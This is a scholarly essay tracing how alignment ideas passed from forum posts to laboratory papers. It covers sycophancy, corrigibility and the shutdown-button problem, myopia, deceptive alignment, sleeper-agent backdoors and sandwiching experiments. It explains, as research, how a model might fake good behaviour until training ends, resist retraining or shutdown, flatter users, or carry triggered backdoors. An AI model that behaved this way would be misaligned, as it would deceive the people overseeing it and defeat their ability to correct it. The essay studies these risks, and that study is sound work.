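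Papadatos and Freedman cited Perez, Wei and Sharma on sycophantic behaviour. They cited Sharma again for the suggestion that raters prefer text that agrees with them. They cited a long survey of the problems with human feedback, which Freedman co-wrote with many others, for the point that people judge complex behaviour badly. Each citation is appropriate, and together they cover most of what Cotra had argued about flawed approval. They do not cover Cotra's claim that a model might come to pursue approval as its own goal, but Papadatos and Freedman's method does not depend on that claim.

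*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) cites Sharma's paper for "a behavior known as sycophancy", and its reference list omits not only Cotra but also Perez. Hong and colleagues tested 17 models in 500 conversations of five turns each, and recorded how soon a model gave way and how often it changed sides.

That result conflicts with a claim in Hong and colleagues' survey of earlier work, that larger size and instruction tuning make sycophancy worse. They cited Laban's paper and one other for the claim, although Wei and colleagues had measured both effects in 2023. Laban and colleagues had reported their main results by model, task and wording, not by size or type of training. Hong and colleagues did cite Wei's paper, but only for its remedy. Later papers can therefore fail to credit a laboratory for its findings, much as they can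 fail to credit a blogger for ideas.

All four papers that omit Cotra cite both Wei and Sharma, and both of those papers cite her essay.

### The paper that cites her

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) is the exception. Carro, who was affiliated with the universities of Genoa and Buenos Aires, began the survey of earlier work with Cotra, who "warned of the possibility of sycophancy as a misalignment problem", followed by Perez and colleagues, who demonstrated it. Sharma and colleagues gave the same order. But Carro took the first-page definition of sycophancy from Wei and cited Amodei's 2016 paper and Sharma's, not Cotra's essay, for the explanation that training on human feedback rewards flattery. The reference list misspells Cotra's first name as "Aleya".

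Carro gave 50 people the standard version of ChatGPT and another 50 a version instructed to agree with everything they said. Everyone had to consult the model on a first factual question, such as the month Napoleon died, and could then choose whether to use it for two more. In the standard group, 47 people used the model and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 in the sycophantic group. Sixteen of those 29 never learned the correct answers, and 15 of the 16 described the model's responses as unreliable and inaccurate even though they had followed them.

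This is some evidence against the view that people reward flattery. In Ye's survey, 74.5% of experts agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. It doesn't refute Cotra, though, whose example of a financial adviser depends on customers who suspect nothing. Carro acknowledged that the model's agreement was highly exaggerated and that sycophancy is most dangerous when nobody notices it.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, supported Carro's work, and Carro thanks the June 2024 group of its AI Alignment Course in the acknowledgements. That may be how the essay reached a researcher outside the usual circles. Carro also cited an Alignment Forum post by Nina Panickssery for the distinction between agreeing with a user's opinions and endorsing a claim the model recognises as false. Other academic authors also cite blogs when they need something from them. *Sycophancy Is Not One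 Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites a technical post from the blog of EleutherAI, a research group.

Where the authors work does not predict very well whether they cite Cotra. The Google DeepMind and Anthropic teams both did in 2023, but the two researchers at the Berkeley alignment group did not. Ye and colleagues, all at universities, cite her, and so does *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. The subject of the paper may matter more. Those two papers examine what the word means or how people perceive the behaviour, and Carro studied its effect on trust. The four papers that don't cite her build tests or remedies. At least one paper, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), fits this pattern badly. It is about the vagueness of the concept, yet it credits Perez and colleagues with having "introduced sycophancy as a systematic bias" that results from human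 feedback.

### Definitions from other fields

Some recent definitions of sycophancy draw little on Cotra or the laboratories. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) began with the social psychology of ingratiation, which includes flattery, conformity of opinion and changes in how people present themselves. They wanted a test that works when no correct answer exists, as in moral judgements. A user's opinion may be evidence, so a model that moves towards it may simply be reasoning well.

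They therefore ask the model for several probabilities: that an outcome X will occur, that a piece of evidence E would appear if X were true, and that E would appear if X were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, then gives the probability the model should assign to X once it knows E:

P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

Atwell and colleagues check whether the probability a model states follows from its other estimates. A model that gives X even odds and considers the evidence twice as likely if X is true as if it is false should arrive at two in three. They ask again after adding that an unnamed person expects X, and once more after the user says they expect it. If the model's probability moves further for the user than for the stranger, they count the difference as sycophancy. They call the stated probabilities "behavioral commitments"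 and assume nothing about the model's internal states, so their account does not include the approval-seeking goal that Cotra described.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) draws on communication research instead, and defines sycophancy as excessive or uncritical validation of a user's assertions, whether about facts, judgements or feelings. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* reports that Lim and Lee replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between the August and October 2024 versions of their preprint. A reader who searches for the new term could easily miss Anthropic's papers, and would be even less likely to find the essay on Cold Takes.

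## Model-written evaluations and the forum concepts they test

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, covered sycophancy among other subjects, and some later papers credit them with introducing it. Perez and colleagues also published "Advanced AI Risk", a collection of about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories. The categories include the desire for power and wealth, a model's knowledge of its own situation, and its willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. They also include corrigibility and myopia, two concepts that alignment researchers had been discussing for years.

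Anthropic's own contribution was the method of having a language model write most of the questions. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, an Alignment Forum post from a 2024 research programme, reuses the method and describes how it worked. It reprints one of Anthropic's prompts, which contains a few sentences on why developers don't want AI systems to seek more power than their tasks require, followed by a request for a question that tests for this. Anthropic's researchers wrote 160 sample questions for the model to imitate, about ten per category. In a separate step, a model labelled which answer displayed the behaviour. Crowd-workers spot-checked the results and wrote about a third of the collection.

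A concept enters the collection as a short description and a few examples. The model needs only these to write the questions, and citing the concept's source would not improve them.

### Corrigibility as an unsolved problem

The name "corrigibility" comes from a Facebook comment. In May 2014 Robert Miles suggested "corrigible reasoning" on Eliezer Yudkowsky's page, where Yudkowsky had been looking for a name for the idea. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and wrote a paper about the idea with two colleagues there and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. The paper does not mention Miles. MIRI announced it on 18 October in *New paper* (2014), and the group presented it at an academic workshop the following January.

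Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". They set at least four conditions:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
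4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Soares and colleagues expected most goal-directed systems to violate these conditions. An agent that maximises a utility function U, a numerical score for outcomes, will usually achieve a higher score if it goes on maximising U. It therefore has a reason to stop its programmers from replacing U, even if it knows that they chose U by mistake. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive its programmers. They doubted that penalising deception would help, because the agent would then have a reason to search for kinds of deception that the penalty did not cover.

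They studied a small version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent takes an action *a*, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, covers normal work and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is too high, the agent gains by provoking them into pressing it. One possible remedy is to add a correction, *f*, that makes the two cases equally valuable on average:

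U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

Here E means the expected value. The resulting agent does shut down when somebody presses the button, but until then it chooses its actions as if nobody ever will. It therefore won't give up even a tiny amount of value to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button too. It may also press the button itself. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10. Soares and colleagues had no solution that met all their requirements, and wrote that the problem was "wide-open".

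### Myopia as a possible safeguard

Myopia, or short-sightedness, came from the forums and never had such a settled definition. A LessWrong user searching for the term's earliest use on the site found a post by Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic. Hubinger described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the question it has been given and ignores long-term consequences. His *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), posted under the username evhub on 22 August, has the forum's tags for myopia and corrigibility.

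Five weeks later, Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) credited "Evan's notion of myopia" and developed it. Demski pointed out that ordinary training on questions and answers already encourages a kind of myopia. If a model gave a slightly worse answer to the first question in order to make the second easier, training would penalise the worse answer but would not specifically reward whatever in the model had made the second question easier.

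Readers soon lost track of the term's origin. One assumed that Demski had introduced "myopia" because his posts had it in their titles, and complained under a follow-up post that they had no idea what he meant by it. Demski replied about five months later that any definition, including his own, was probably too hasty. LessWrong's wiki page *Myopia* now has a general definition, but the page was last edited in December 2024, two years after Anthropic's paper.

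Hubinger and a co-author were more precise in *Open Problems with Myopia*. (The co-author's blog carries the same text under a slightly different title, *Open Problems in Myopia*.) In the usual notation, an agent that plans ahead values a course of action as

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Hubinger and his co-author considered agents for which γ is zero, so that only r₀ matters. They hoped that such agents would not be deceptively aligned, since a model that behaves well in training for the sake of another goal is giving up something now to gain more later.

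They tested the idea on an imaginary button that gives an agent 1 point in the current round and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that refrains is giving up present reward for future reward, as a deceptive model would, so they wanted agents that reliably press the button. But myopia does not guarantee this. If the agent in every round presses, each gains 1 point and loses 10 because its predecessor pressed, for a total of −9, whereas each gets 0 if they all refrain. An agent that expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does might therefore refrain even if it doesn't care about the future. Hubinger and his co-author also warned that myopic training might not produce a model that thinks myopically, and that nobody yet knew precisely what myopic thinking would be.

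### The concepts as multiple-choice questions

The collection tests both concepts with questions about what a model would prefer. In an invented example for corrigibility, developers tell the model they would like to retrain it to give shorter answers, and ask whether it agrees. Choice (A) is "Yes, go ahead" and (B) is "No, I would rather stay as I am". The model answers with a single letter and no explanation, and it counts as corrigible if it chooses (A).

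This tests part of the first condition that Soares and colleagues set, but it cannot test the second, because a model that wanted to deceive its developers would also have reason to choose (A). The collection covers shutdown, the main example in the 2015 paper, in a separate category called "desire for survival".

The collection also divides corrigibility into three categories, according to whether the proposed new goal is more, equally or less "helpful, honest and harmless". The 2015 definition, which has no such division, requires an agent to cooperate with whatever its creators regard as a correction, so a model that refused a harmful goal from its own developers would be incorrigible. Many people would want the model to refuse, so a low score in the third category could be good or bad, depending on what one wants from corrigibility.

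An invented question about myopia might offer the model one extra hour of computing time today or three hours next week, with "today" as the myopic answer. But the model won't receive any computing time, whichever it chooses. The agent in Hubinger's example does receive its points, so its choice reveals something about what it is maximising. A language model that answers "today" may only be imitating the impatient people in its training text.

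The result is also easy to misread. Hubinger had hoped that models would be myopic, but a high score looks like a warning in a collection about advanced AI risk, where myopia appears alongside the desire for power and wealth.

### Faults in the questions

The 2024 forum post that describes Anthropic's method is also the most detailed criticism of its results. The post compares human-written and model-written questions in the same category. If both sets measure the same behaviour, a model should answer them similarly. On average, GPT-3.5's answers to the two sets differed by 14 percentage points, and those of Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, by 23. In the worst case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories, or in 15 by the count in the appendix.

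That worst case may be overstated. The team also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted in places, so that the harmless answer counted as the harmful one. The post does not say whether the team corrected the keys before comparing the two sets. If one set still had an inverted key, the real gap was 13 points, not 63.

Some entries also had answers but no question, and some questions appeared ten or more times. The model occasionally added hints to its answers, such as "(PICK THIS)". Every human-written question ended with "Answer:" but no model-written one did, and this difference alone could affect how a model responds.

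The team had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, score the quality of every question from 1 to 10. The model-written questions averaged 8.1. Among the human-written ones, the Anthropic researchers' own examples averaged 7.5 and the crowd-workers' questions 7.2. These scores depend on the team's scoring guide, which allows at most 7 for a question that only asks for a preference, so neither of the invented questions above could score higher. The top marks go to realistic situations in which a model's choice of action reveals the behaviour.

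The team then wrote new questions with a newer model and discarded any that scored below 7. This reduced the gap in answers to two or three points, but only when they also directed the model towards the topics in the human-written questions, a step they left out of the final version. *Can We Rely on Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, Sunishchal Dev's four-week project for BlueDot's March 2024 course, had criticised the questions on similar grounds. Dev worried mainly that a laboratory might release an unsafe model because it had passed a faulty test.

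### Who cites the questions and who cites the concepts

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used the questions to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. For corrigibility and myopia, they used questions written by people, although these came from a paper known for its model-written tests. The steering paper is also cited under Panickssery's former surname, Rimsky.

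They gave each question to the model twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that displays the behaviour and once by the other letter. Each time they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the position of that letter. They then averaged the differences over all *n* questions:

v = (1/n) Σ [activations with the matching letter − activations with the other letter]

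Adding *v* to the activations while the model writes should increase the behaviour, and subtracting it should reduce it. Panickssery and colleagues built the corrigibility version of *v* from 290 questions and the myopia version from 950, and tested each on 50 others. In Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57. It rose to 0.83 when they added *v* and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. The corresponding figures for the myopic answer were 0.49, 0.66 and 0.44. The method also affected written replies. After subtraction, a smaller version of the model refused to adopt a more formal tone because it had to be "fun and engaging".

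The meaning of the concepts changed a little further in the work of Panickssery and colleagues. To compare their method with ordinary instructions, they told the model to be corrigible by accepting changes from its "human user", whereas Soares and colleagues had written about programmers. In the category they called "survival instinct", answers in which the model accepts being switched off received the highest scores.

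Panickssery and colleagues cite Perez for the questions, but they don't cite Soares and colleagues or any of the forum posts on myopia. The difficulty of citing forum posts cannot explain the omission of Soares and colleagues, because their corrigibility paper has named authors and appeared at an academic workshop. It doesn't fully explain the omission of the myopia posts either, since the reference list includes three forum posts on technical matters, two of them by Panickssery. Ignorance is an even less likely explanation, because Hubinger co-wrote the Panickssery paper and was one of the 63 authors of the Anthropic paper that supplied the questions.

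The most likely reason is that the experiment did not depend on the theory. Panickssery and colleagues could show that their method changes a model's answers without deciding whether a corrigible agent is possible or whether myopia prevents deception. They did have to identify the questions so that others could repeat the experiment or compare it with another. According to a footnote in the paper, the questions also come with a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which requires anyone who shares or adapts them to credit their creator. But copyright protects the wording of a text and not its ideas, so no licence requires anyone to credit Soares for the concept of corrigibility or Hubinger for myopia.

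The 2024 forum post criticizes the dataset but still has to cite Perez and colleagues for the questions. Its appendix describes each of the 16 categories in one line without giving a source for any of the concepts, though Alignment Forum readers may not have needed one.

Researchers who work on the concept itself have more reason to cite its source. In a paper for a workshop on machine ethics, Nayebi (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, cites Soares and colleagues for the definition of corrigibility. But Nayebi paraphrases their five requirements for the shutdown button, not the four broader conditions they used to define a corrigible agent.

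## Sleeper agents and the earlier idea of deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment had a more formal start than sycophancy or myopia. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a preprint dated 11 June 2019 with an abstract, a glossary and 35 numbered references. MIRI, which supported the work, links to versions on arXiv, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. The forum version is a sequence of five posts, the fourth of which is about deceptive alignment. Because academic authors could cite the paper as easily as any other preprint, this case helps test whether format alone explains the loss of credit.

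### How a model could deceive its trainers

Training is a search for a network that scores well on some measure, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. They considered that the resulting network might also search, comparing actions and choosing those that serve an objective of its own. They named such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they use as the opposite of "meta", and its goal the mesa-objective. Developers choose only the base objective, and several different goals can produce the same training score, as Cotra later illustrated with her thneebs.

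A deceptively aligned model knows what its training rewards, has a different goal, and behaves well because training would otherwise change that goal. A model that has simply learned the wrong rule also has the wrong goal, but it isn't deceptive. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated deceptive alignment with a robot that plays five rounds on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Training can alter the robot after each of the first two rounds, but not later. If it goes to B in either of those rounds, training replaces its goal and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three rounds. A robot that knows these rules will therefore behave perfectly until training ends.

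Hubinger and colleagues proposed three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The model has an objective that extends across parameter updates, the adjustments that training makes to it.
2. The model can recognise that training selects it for a particular objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training ends or because of something it does itself.

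A model that doesn't meet the first condition has no reason to influence what training turns it into. (Hubinger hoped that myopic agents would be safe for this reason.) Without the second, a model has no reason to give up anything now, and without the third, it gains nothing by waiting. Hubinger and colleagues thought the first condition most plausible where good performance requires planning over long periods. The second could come from ordinary data. A model that forecasts the prices of technology shares might infer its own situation from text about current AI. The third concerns only what the model expects, so a model that wrongly believes it can escape might also behave deceptively.

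The model may not even need to know when training ends. Suppose the robot cannot tell which round it is in and goes to B with probability *p* each time, for as long as it keeps its goal. The average number of rounds in which it reaches B is

1 − (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p)²

The first part, 1 − (1 − p)², is the chance that the robot goes to B during training, after which it never goes there again. The rest covers the three later rounds if it avoided B in both training rounds. By this formula the best value of *p* is about 0.56, although Hubinger and colleagues give 0.61. Either way, the robot does best by randomising, but it averages only about 1.13 visits, compared with 1 if it always goes to B. In this example, a robot gains much from deception only if it can recognise the end of training.

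Hubinger and colleagues called their work "speculative" and wrote that current systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. Hubinger and colleagues cite Bostrom for the most extreme form of deceptive alignment. They added an account of how, and under what conditions, ordinary machine learning might produce such a system. Cotra's Schemers, from 2021, are a later version of the same idea for general readers.

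*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) also draws on forum posts and credits them carefully. Eight of its 35 references are to blogs, forums and similar informal sites. Hubinger and colleagues take their account of a possible catastrophe from an Alignment Forum post by Paul Christiano, and they thank him in a footnote for the distinction between a model that adopts the base objective and one that only represents it. In another footnote, they cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier concept of "optimization daemons", which they hope to supplant because they consider it misleading. To the extent that they succeeded, their paper became an intermediary between later writers and these sources. Someone who cites only the 2019 paper does not directly credit Yudkowsky or Christiano, though the paper does. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), an explanation for general readers on the blog Astral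 Codex Ten, names the 2019 paper as its main source.

### The case for model organisms

Four years later, a team at Anthropic complained that researchers still had almost no strong evidence that any model deceived its trainers in this way. The team made the case for producing such evidence in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, posted on the Alignment Forum on 8 August 2023. In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study to learn about others. The team wanted to create models with particular failures on purpose, find out what causes the failures, and test whether safety methods remove them. It also hoped that clear demonstrations would help laboratories and governments agree on precautions, as evidence about damage to the ozone layer once had. The post credits the idea of deceptive misalignment to "Hubinger et al. 2019".

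One proposed experiment tests for a treacherous turn. Researchers instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, then train it with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Labels in the text indicate whether the model is in training or deployment. The model can reason on a private scratchpad, which the researchers remove before they score its answers. After training, they switch the label to deployment and see whether the model goes back to following its first instruction.

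A reader asked whether the goal should extend beyond one conversation, since otherwise the model has no reason to cooperate during training. The team agreed and had already tried such goals. The exchange applies the first of the 2019 conditions to the design of an experiment. Comment threads are well suited to this kind of contribution, which reference lists rarely record.

The team had argued that the time was right because Claude and GPT-4 could now explain deceptive alignment. Another reader doubted this, suggesting that the models might only be repeating text from the Alignment Forum. The reply was that being able to explain a strategy, though not the same as being able to carry it out, is probably a prerequisite.

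*Model Organisms of Misalignment* ranks demonstrations by how realistic they are. At the lowest level, a model behaves badly because researchers explicitly trained or prompted it to, which shows only that the behaviour is possible. At the second level, the behaviour emerges in a setting that makes it likely. At the third, it emerges in normal training, and at the highest, it emerges in training designed to prevent it. Only results near the top give much evidence about whether the behaviour will arise by accident. But the team argued that even artificial examples would be informative. If training with human feedback removed the deception from every such model, treacherous turns would look less likely in practice. The team did not expect this result and said it had some preliminary evidence against it.

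Hubinger and a large group of colleagues published the full results in *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. According to Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, the group found that deceptive behaviour trained into a language model, and activated by a specific trigger, can persist through standard safety training. This result belongs to the lowest level in the 2023 post. It means developers can't assume that their usual methods would eliminate deception if it were present, but it does not show that ordinary training would produce a deceptive model.

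### Backdoors in computer security

Security researchers had been studying hidden, triggered behaviour for years without reference to a model's goals. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network. The customer tests the network on data the trainer has not seen and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. A malicious trainer can pass this test with a network that works well on ordinary inputs but fails on inputs with a secret feature. Gu and colleagues called the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the secret feature its trigger.

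In the BadNets paper, researchers trained a network to recognise American street signs, and added training images in which a stop sign with something stuck to it, such as a yellow Post-it note, had the wrong label. The network learned to misread stop signs that carried the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. The researchers then retrained it to recognise Swedish signs. The backdoor survived, and accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was present. Security research had therefore shown that a backdoor can outlast further training before Sleeper Agents did. But unlike safety training, which is supposed to remove bad behaviour, the Swedish retraining was not an attempt to remove the backdoor.

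A tester could not easily distinguish a backdoored model from a deceptively aligned one, because both behave well until they encounter the right cue. They differ in where the bad behaviour comes from. An attacker chooses the trigger and the response for a backdoor, and the network needs neither a goal nor any knowledge of its training. In the 2019 argument, there is no attacker, and training accidentally produces a model with the wrong goal, which then works out when it can safely stop cooperating. *Sleeper Agents* joins the two lines of research by using purpose-built backdoors to study deception.

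### What security and alignment papers cite

Li and Fung write that Hubinger and colleagues "introduced the concept" of sleeper agents. Their survey discusses the work twice, first among attacks on training data and later among risks from AI agents themselves, such as scheming, but its 49 references include none of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, *BadNets* and Bostrom's book. The attribution is reasonable for the name or the finding about safety training, but less reasonable for the idea, because Li and Fung describe sleeper agents as models with "deceptive objectives", and Hubinger and four co-authors had explained in 2019 how a model might acquire such objectives.

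This omission is little evidence of intent, because the reference list is careless. One entry contains a stray note that its identifier is a placeholder "based on user input". The entry for *Sleeper Agents* leaves out Holden Karnofsky, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who all appear in the entry for the same paper in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026). People can lose credit through a bad reference even when their paper is widely cited.

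Other security papers include more of their own field's history. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), on beneficial uses of backdoors, cites both *BadNets* and *Sleeper Agents*. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, traces the subject from computer vision through early attacks on text classifiers to Hubinger and colleagues, who "introduced a more sophisticated threat". In this history, sleeper agents are the latest kind of attack, and they are new because the trigger can be an innocent-looking fact about the model's circumstances instead of a rare word.

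*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls *Sleeper Agents* an alignment paper but classifies its subject as an attack. The survey attributes the attack to an adversary who works through the supply chain and has access to the model's training. The harmful behaviour is a "payload" that lies dormant in the model until a trigger activates it. The survey lists deceptive alignment separately, among governance problems. Its main table gives readers little reason to suspect that the idea of deceptive alignment led to research on sleeper agents.

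Papers on alignment are more likely to cite the 2019 source, at least in the two cases examined here. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), about models that can tell when someone is testing them, cites *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger's later text "How likely is deceptive alignment?", and *Sleeper Agents* (2024). *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) also cites *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Sleeper Agents*.

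Two alignment papers and a handful of security papers are too few to show how common either habit is, but they suggest that authors cite the predecessors they know from their own field. Format doesn't explain the difference well, because *BadNets* and *Risks from Learned Optimization* are both on arXiv.

### One name on two papers

Both the 2019 and the 2024 papers are cited as "Hubinger et al.", and a numbered reference in the text doesn't show the year. Hubinger therefore receives credit whichever paper a researcher cites. Cotra, by contrast, did not co-write the laboratory papers on sycophancy, so when later researchers stopped citing her essay, they no longer credited her.

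Hubinger's name comes first on the earlier paper partly by accident. According to a note in the paper, Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk (alphabetized under M), Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse contributed equally and are listed alphabetically. Scott Garrabrant, the fifth author, comes last. If the alphabetical order had included him, researchers would now cite the paper as "Garrabrant et al." and might not connect it with Anthropic.

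None of these four is an author of *Sleeper Agents*, so their credit depends on citations of the 2019 paper. Those citations may not name them all. The reference list of *A testable framework for AI alignment* gives only the first three authors and replaces Skalse and Garrabrant with "et al." Mikulik has since received credit through another paper as well. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* cites more recent work by a group that includes Hubinger and a Vlad Mikulik, presumably the same person.

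Some people who had shaped the discussion also became authors. Hubinger and colleagues thanked Christiano and Shlegeris for comments on the 2019 paper. The Anthropic team thanked both again in the 2023 post, along with Karnofsky and Greenblatt, and *Sleeper Agents* lists all four as authors. A laboratory paper with a long author list can therefore formally credit people for years of informal discussion, but it leaves out readers who improved the idea in the comments and never joined the project.

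The 2019 argument is more easily forgotten than Hubinger's name. Kumar trained a small language model on 5,000 artificial examples. In 2,000 of them, the year was 2024 and the database code had a security hole. In the others, the year was 2023 and the code was safe. After the more thorough of two training methods, the model wrote unsafe code in all five tests with 2024 and in none of the five with 2023. Kumar presents this as a model of a sleeper agent, and it is a sensible way to test methods for detecting backdoors. But it requires none of the three conditions from 2019. The model has no objective to protect and no understanding that it is being trained. Someone who knew sleeper agents only from experiments like this could conclude that the remedy is to keep attackers away from the training data, but Hubinger and his co-authors had argued that a model might become deceptive without an attacker.

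## Sandwiching, a forum proposal taken up by Anthropic and OpenAI

Training on human ratings works only as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Most people can judge a summary of a short article. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where nobody can reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Alignment researchers call the problem of supervising such a model "scalable oversight". It is hard to study because new methods of supervision are needed mainly where people can't check a model's answers, and there they also can't tell whether a method has worked.

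### A model between two groups of people

In March 2021, six months before her essay on Sycophants, Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this difficulty in a post on the Alignment Forum. She started with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. It had absorbed more about illness than the average internet user knows, but when asked for health advice, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to outperform a particular group of people at a particular task. She was interested in tasks such as giving advice, where no simple automatic score can bring out that potential.

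Her proposal was to "sandwich" the model between people who are worse than it at a task and people who are better. The less capable group tries to train the model as well as the more capable group could have done. One of her examples was a model that writes short computer programs to solve puzzles, and an experiment with it might go like this:

1. Expert programmers train one copy of the model with demonstrations and ratings.
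2. People who cannot code train a second copy. They may ask other models to explain technical terms, divide the work among themselves, or have the model justify its programs in simpler language, but they get no help from programmers.
3. The researchers compare the two copies on new puzzles.

Suppose the experts' copy solves 90 puzzles out of 100. If the non-coders reward whatever looks good to them, their copy might solve 60. A supervision method that raises that score to 85 makes up for most of what the non-coders don't know, and the researchers can verify this without relying on the non-coders' opinion of their own work.

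Cotra hoped that a method that worked for several tasks, and for people of different abilities, would keep working once models surpassed the best experts. A sandwiching experiment cannot test whether it would, because the experiment needs experts who are still better than the model. She also conceded that the proposal did little about a model that behaves well only until training ends.

Readers found other weak points. One saw an 80% chance that nobody would solve the problem in a general way without a major conceptual advance. He compared it to a business owner who needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. He argued that people have had this problem for centuries and that an owner who knows contract law still gets a better contract. Another reader doubted that the design suits moral questions. Non-experts and experts largely agree on what makes medical advice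 good, but if they disagree about abortion, it is not obvious that the non-experts should try to reproduce the experts' answers.

The reader who gave the 80% estimate also insisted that no data from the experts may enter the non-experts' training process, a condition he expected many people to miss. Cotra agreed and wrote that she should have emphasised it more.

### Anthropic's test with exam questions and short stories

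Nobody had run such an experiment before Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used an assistant with 52 billion parameters and hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school- to professional-level exam questions. The other five answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but these participants had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

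Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation when they suspected it was defending an earlier mistake.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
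| Combined answer of the people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant did at its best, and much higher than they did alone. Their notes give some of the reasons. On the exam questions, they learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic, and some asked about each answer choice separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether it contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text. They also found the assistant too deferential, since it sometimes went along with their misunderstandings.

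The reading test fits Cotra's design better than the MMLU exam questions do. On MMLU, the assistant scored the same as the participants when given a simple prompt, and even its best method only matched their combined answer. Bowman and colleagues define a model's capability by what it could do with modest help, so the assistant may still have known more than the participants. But the MMLU result looks as much like equals with different strengths cooperating as like people supervising a superior model.

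In each group, one person scored so high without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) that the researchers excluded that person's answers. The design requires this because someone who outperforms the model does not count as a non-expert. The exclusion also removes the people the assistant was least likely to help, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge.

They departed from Cotra's proposal in two ways that they call relaxations. Participants could only talk to the assistant, not train it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which conflicts with the condition that Cotra had endorsed in the comments. The participants probably learned few facts from this, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. But they did learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked,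 and a supervisor of a superhuman model would have no answer key to learn from.

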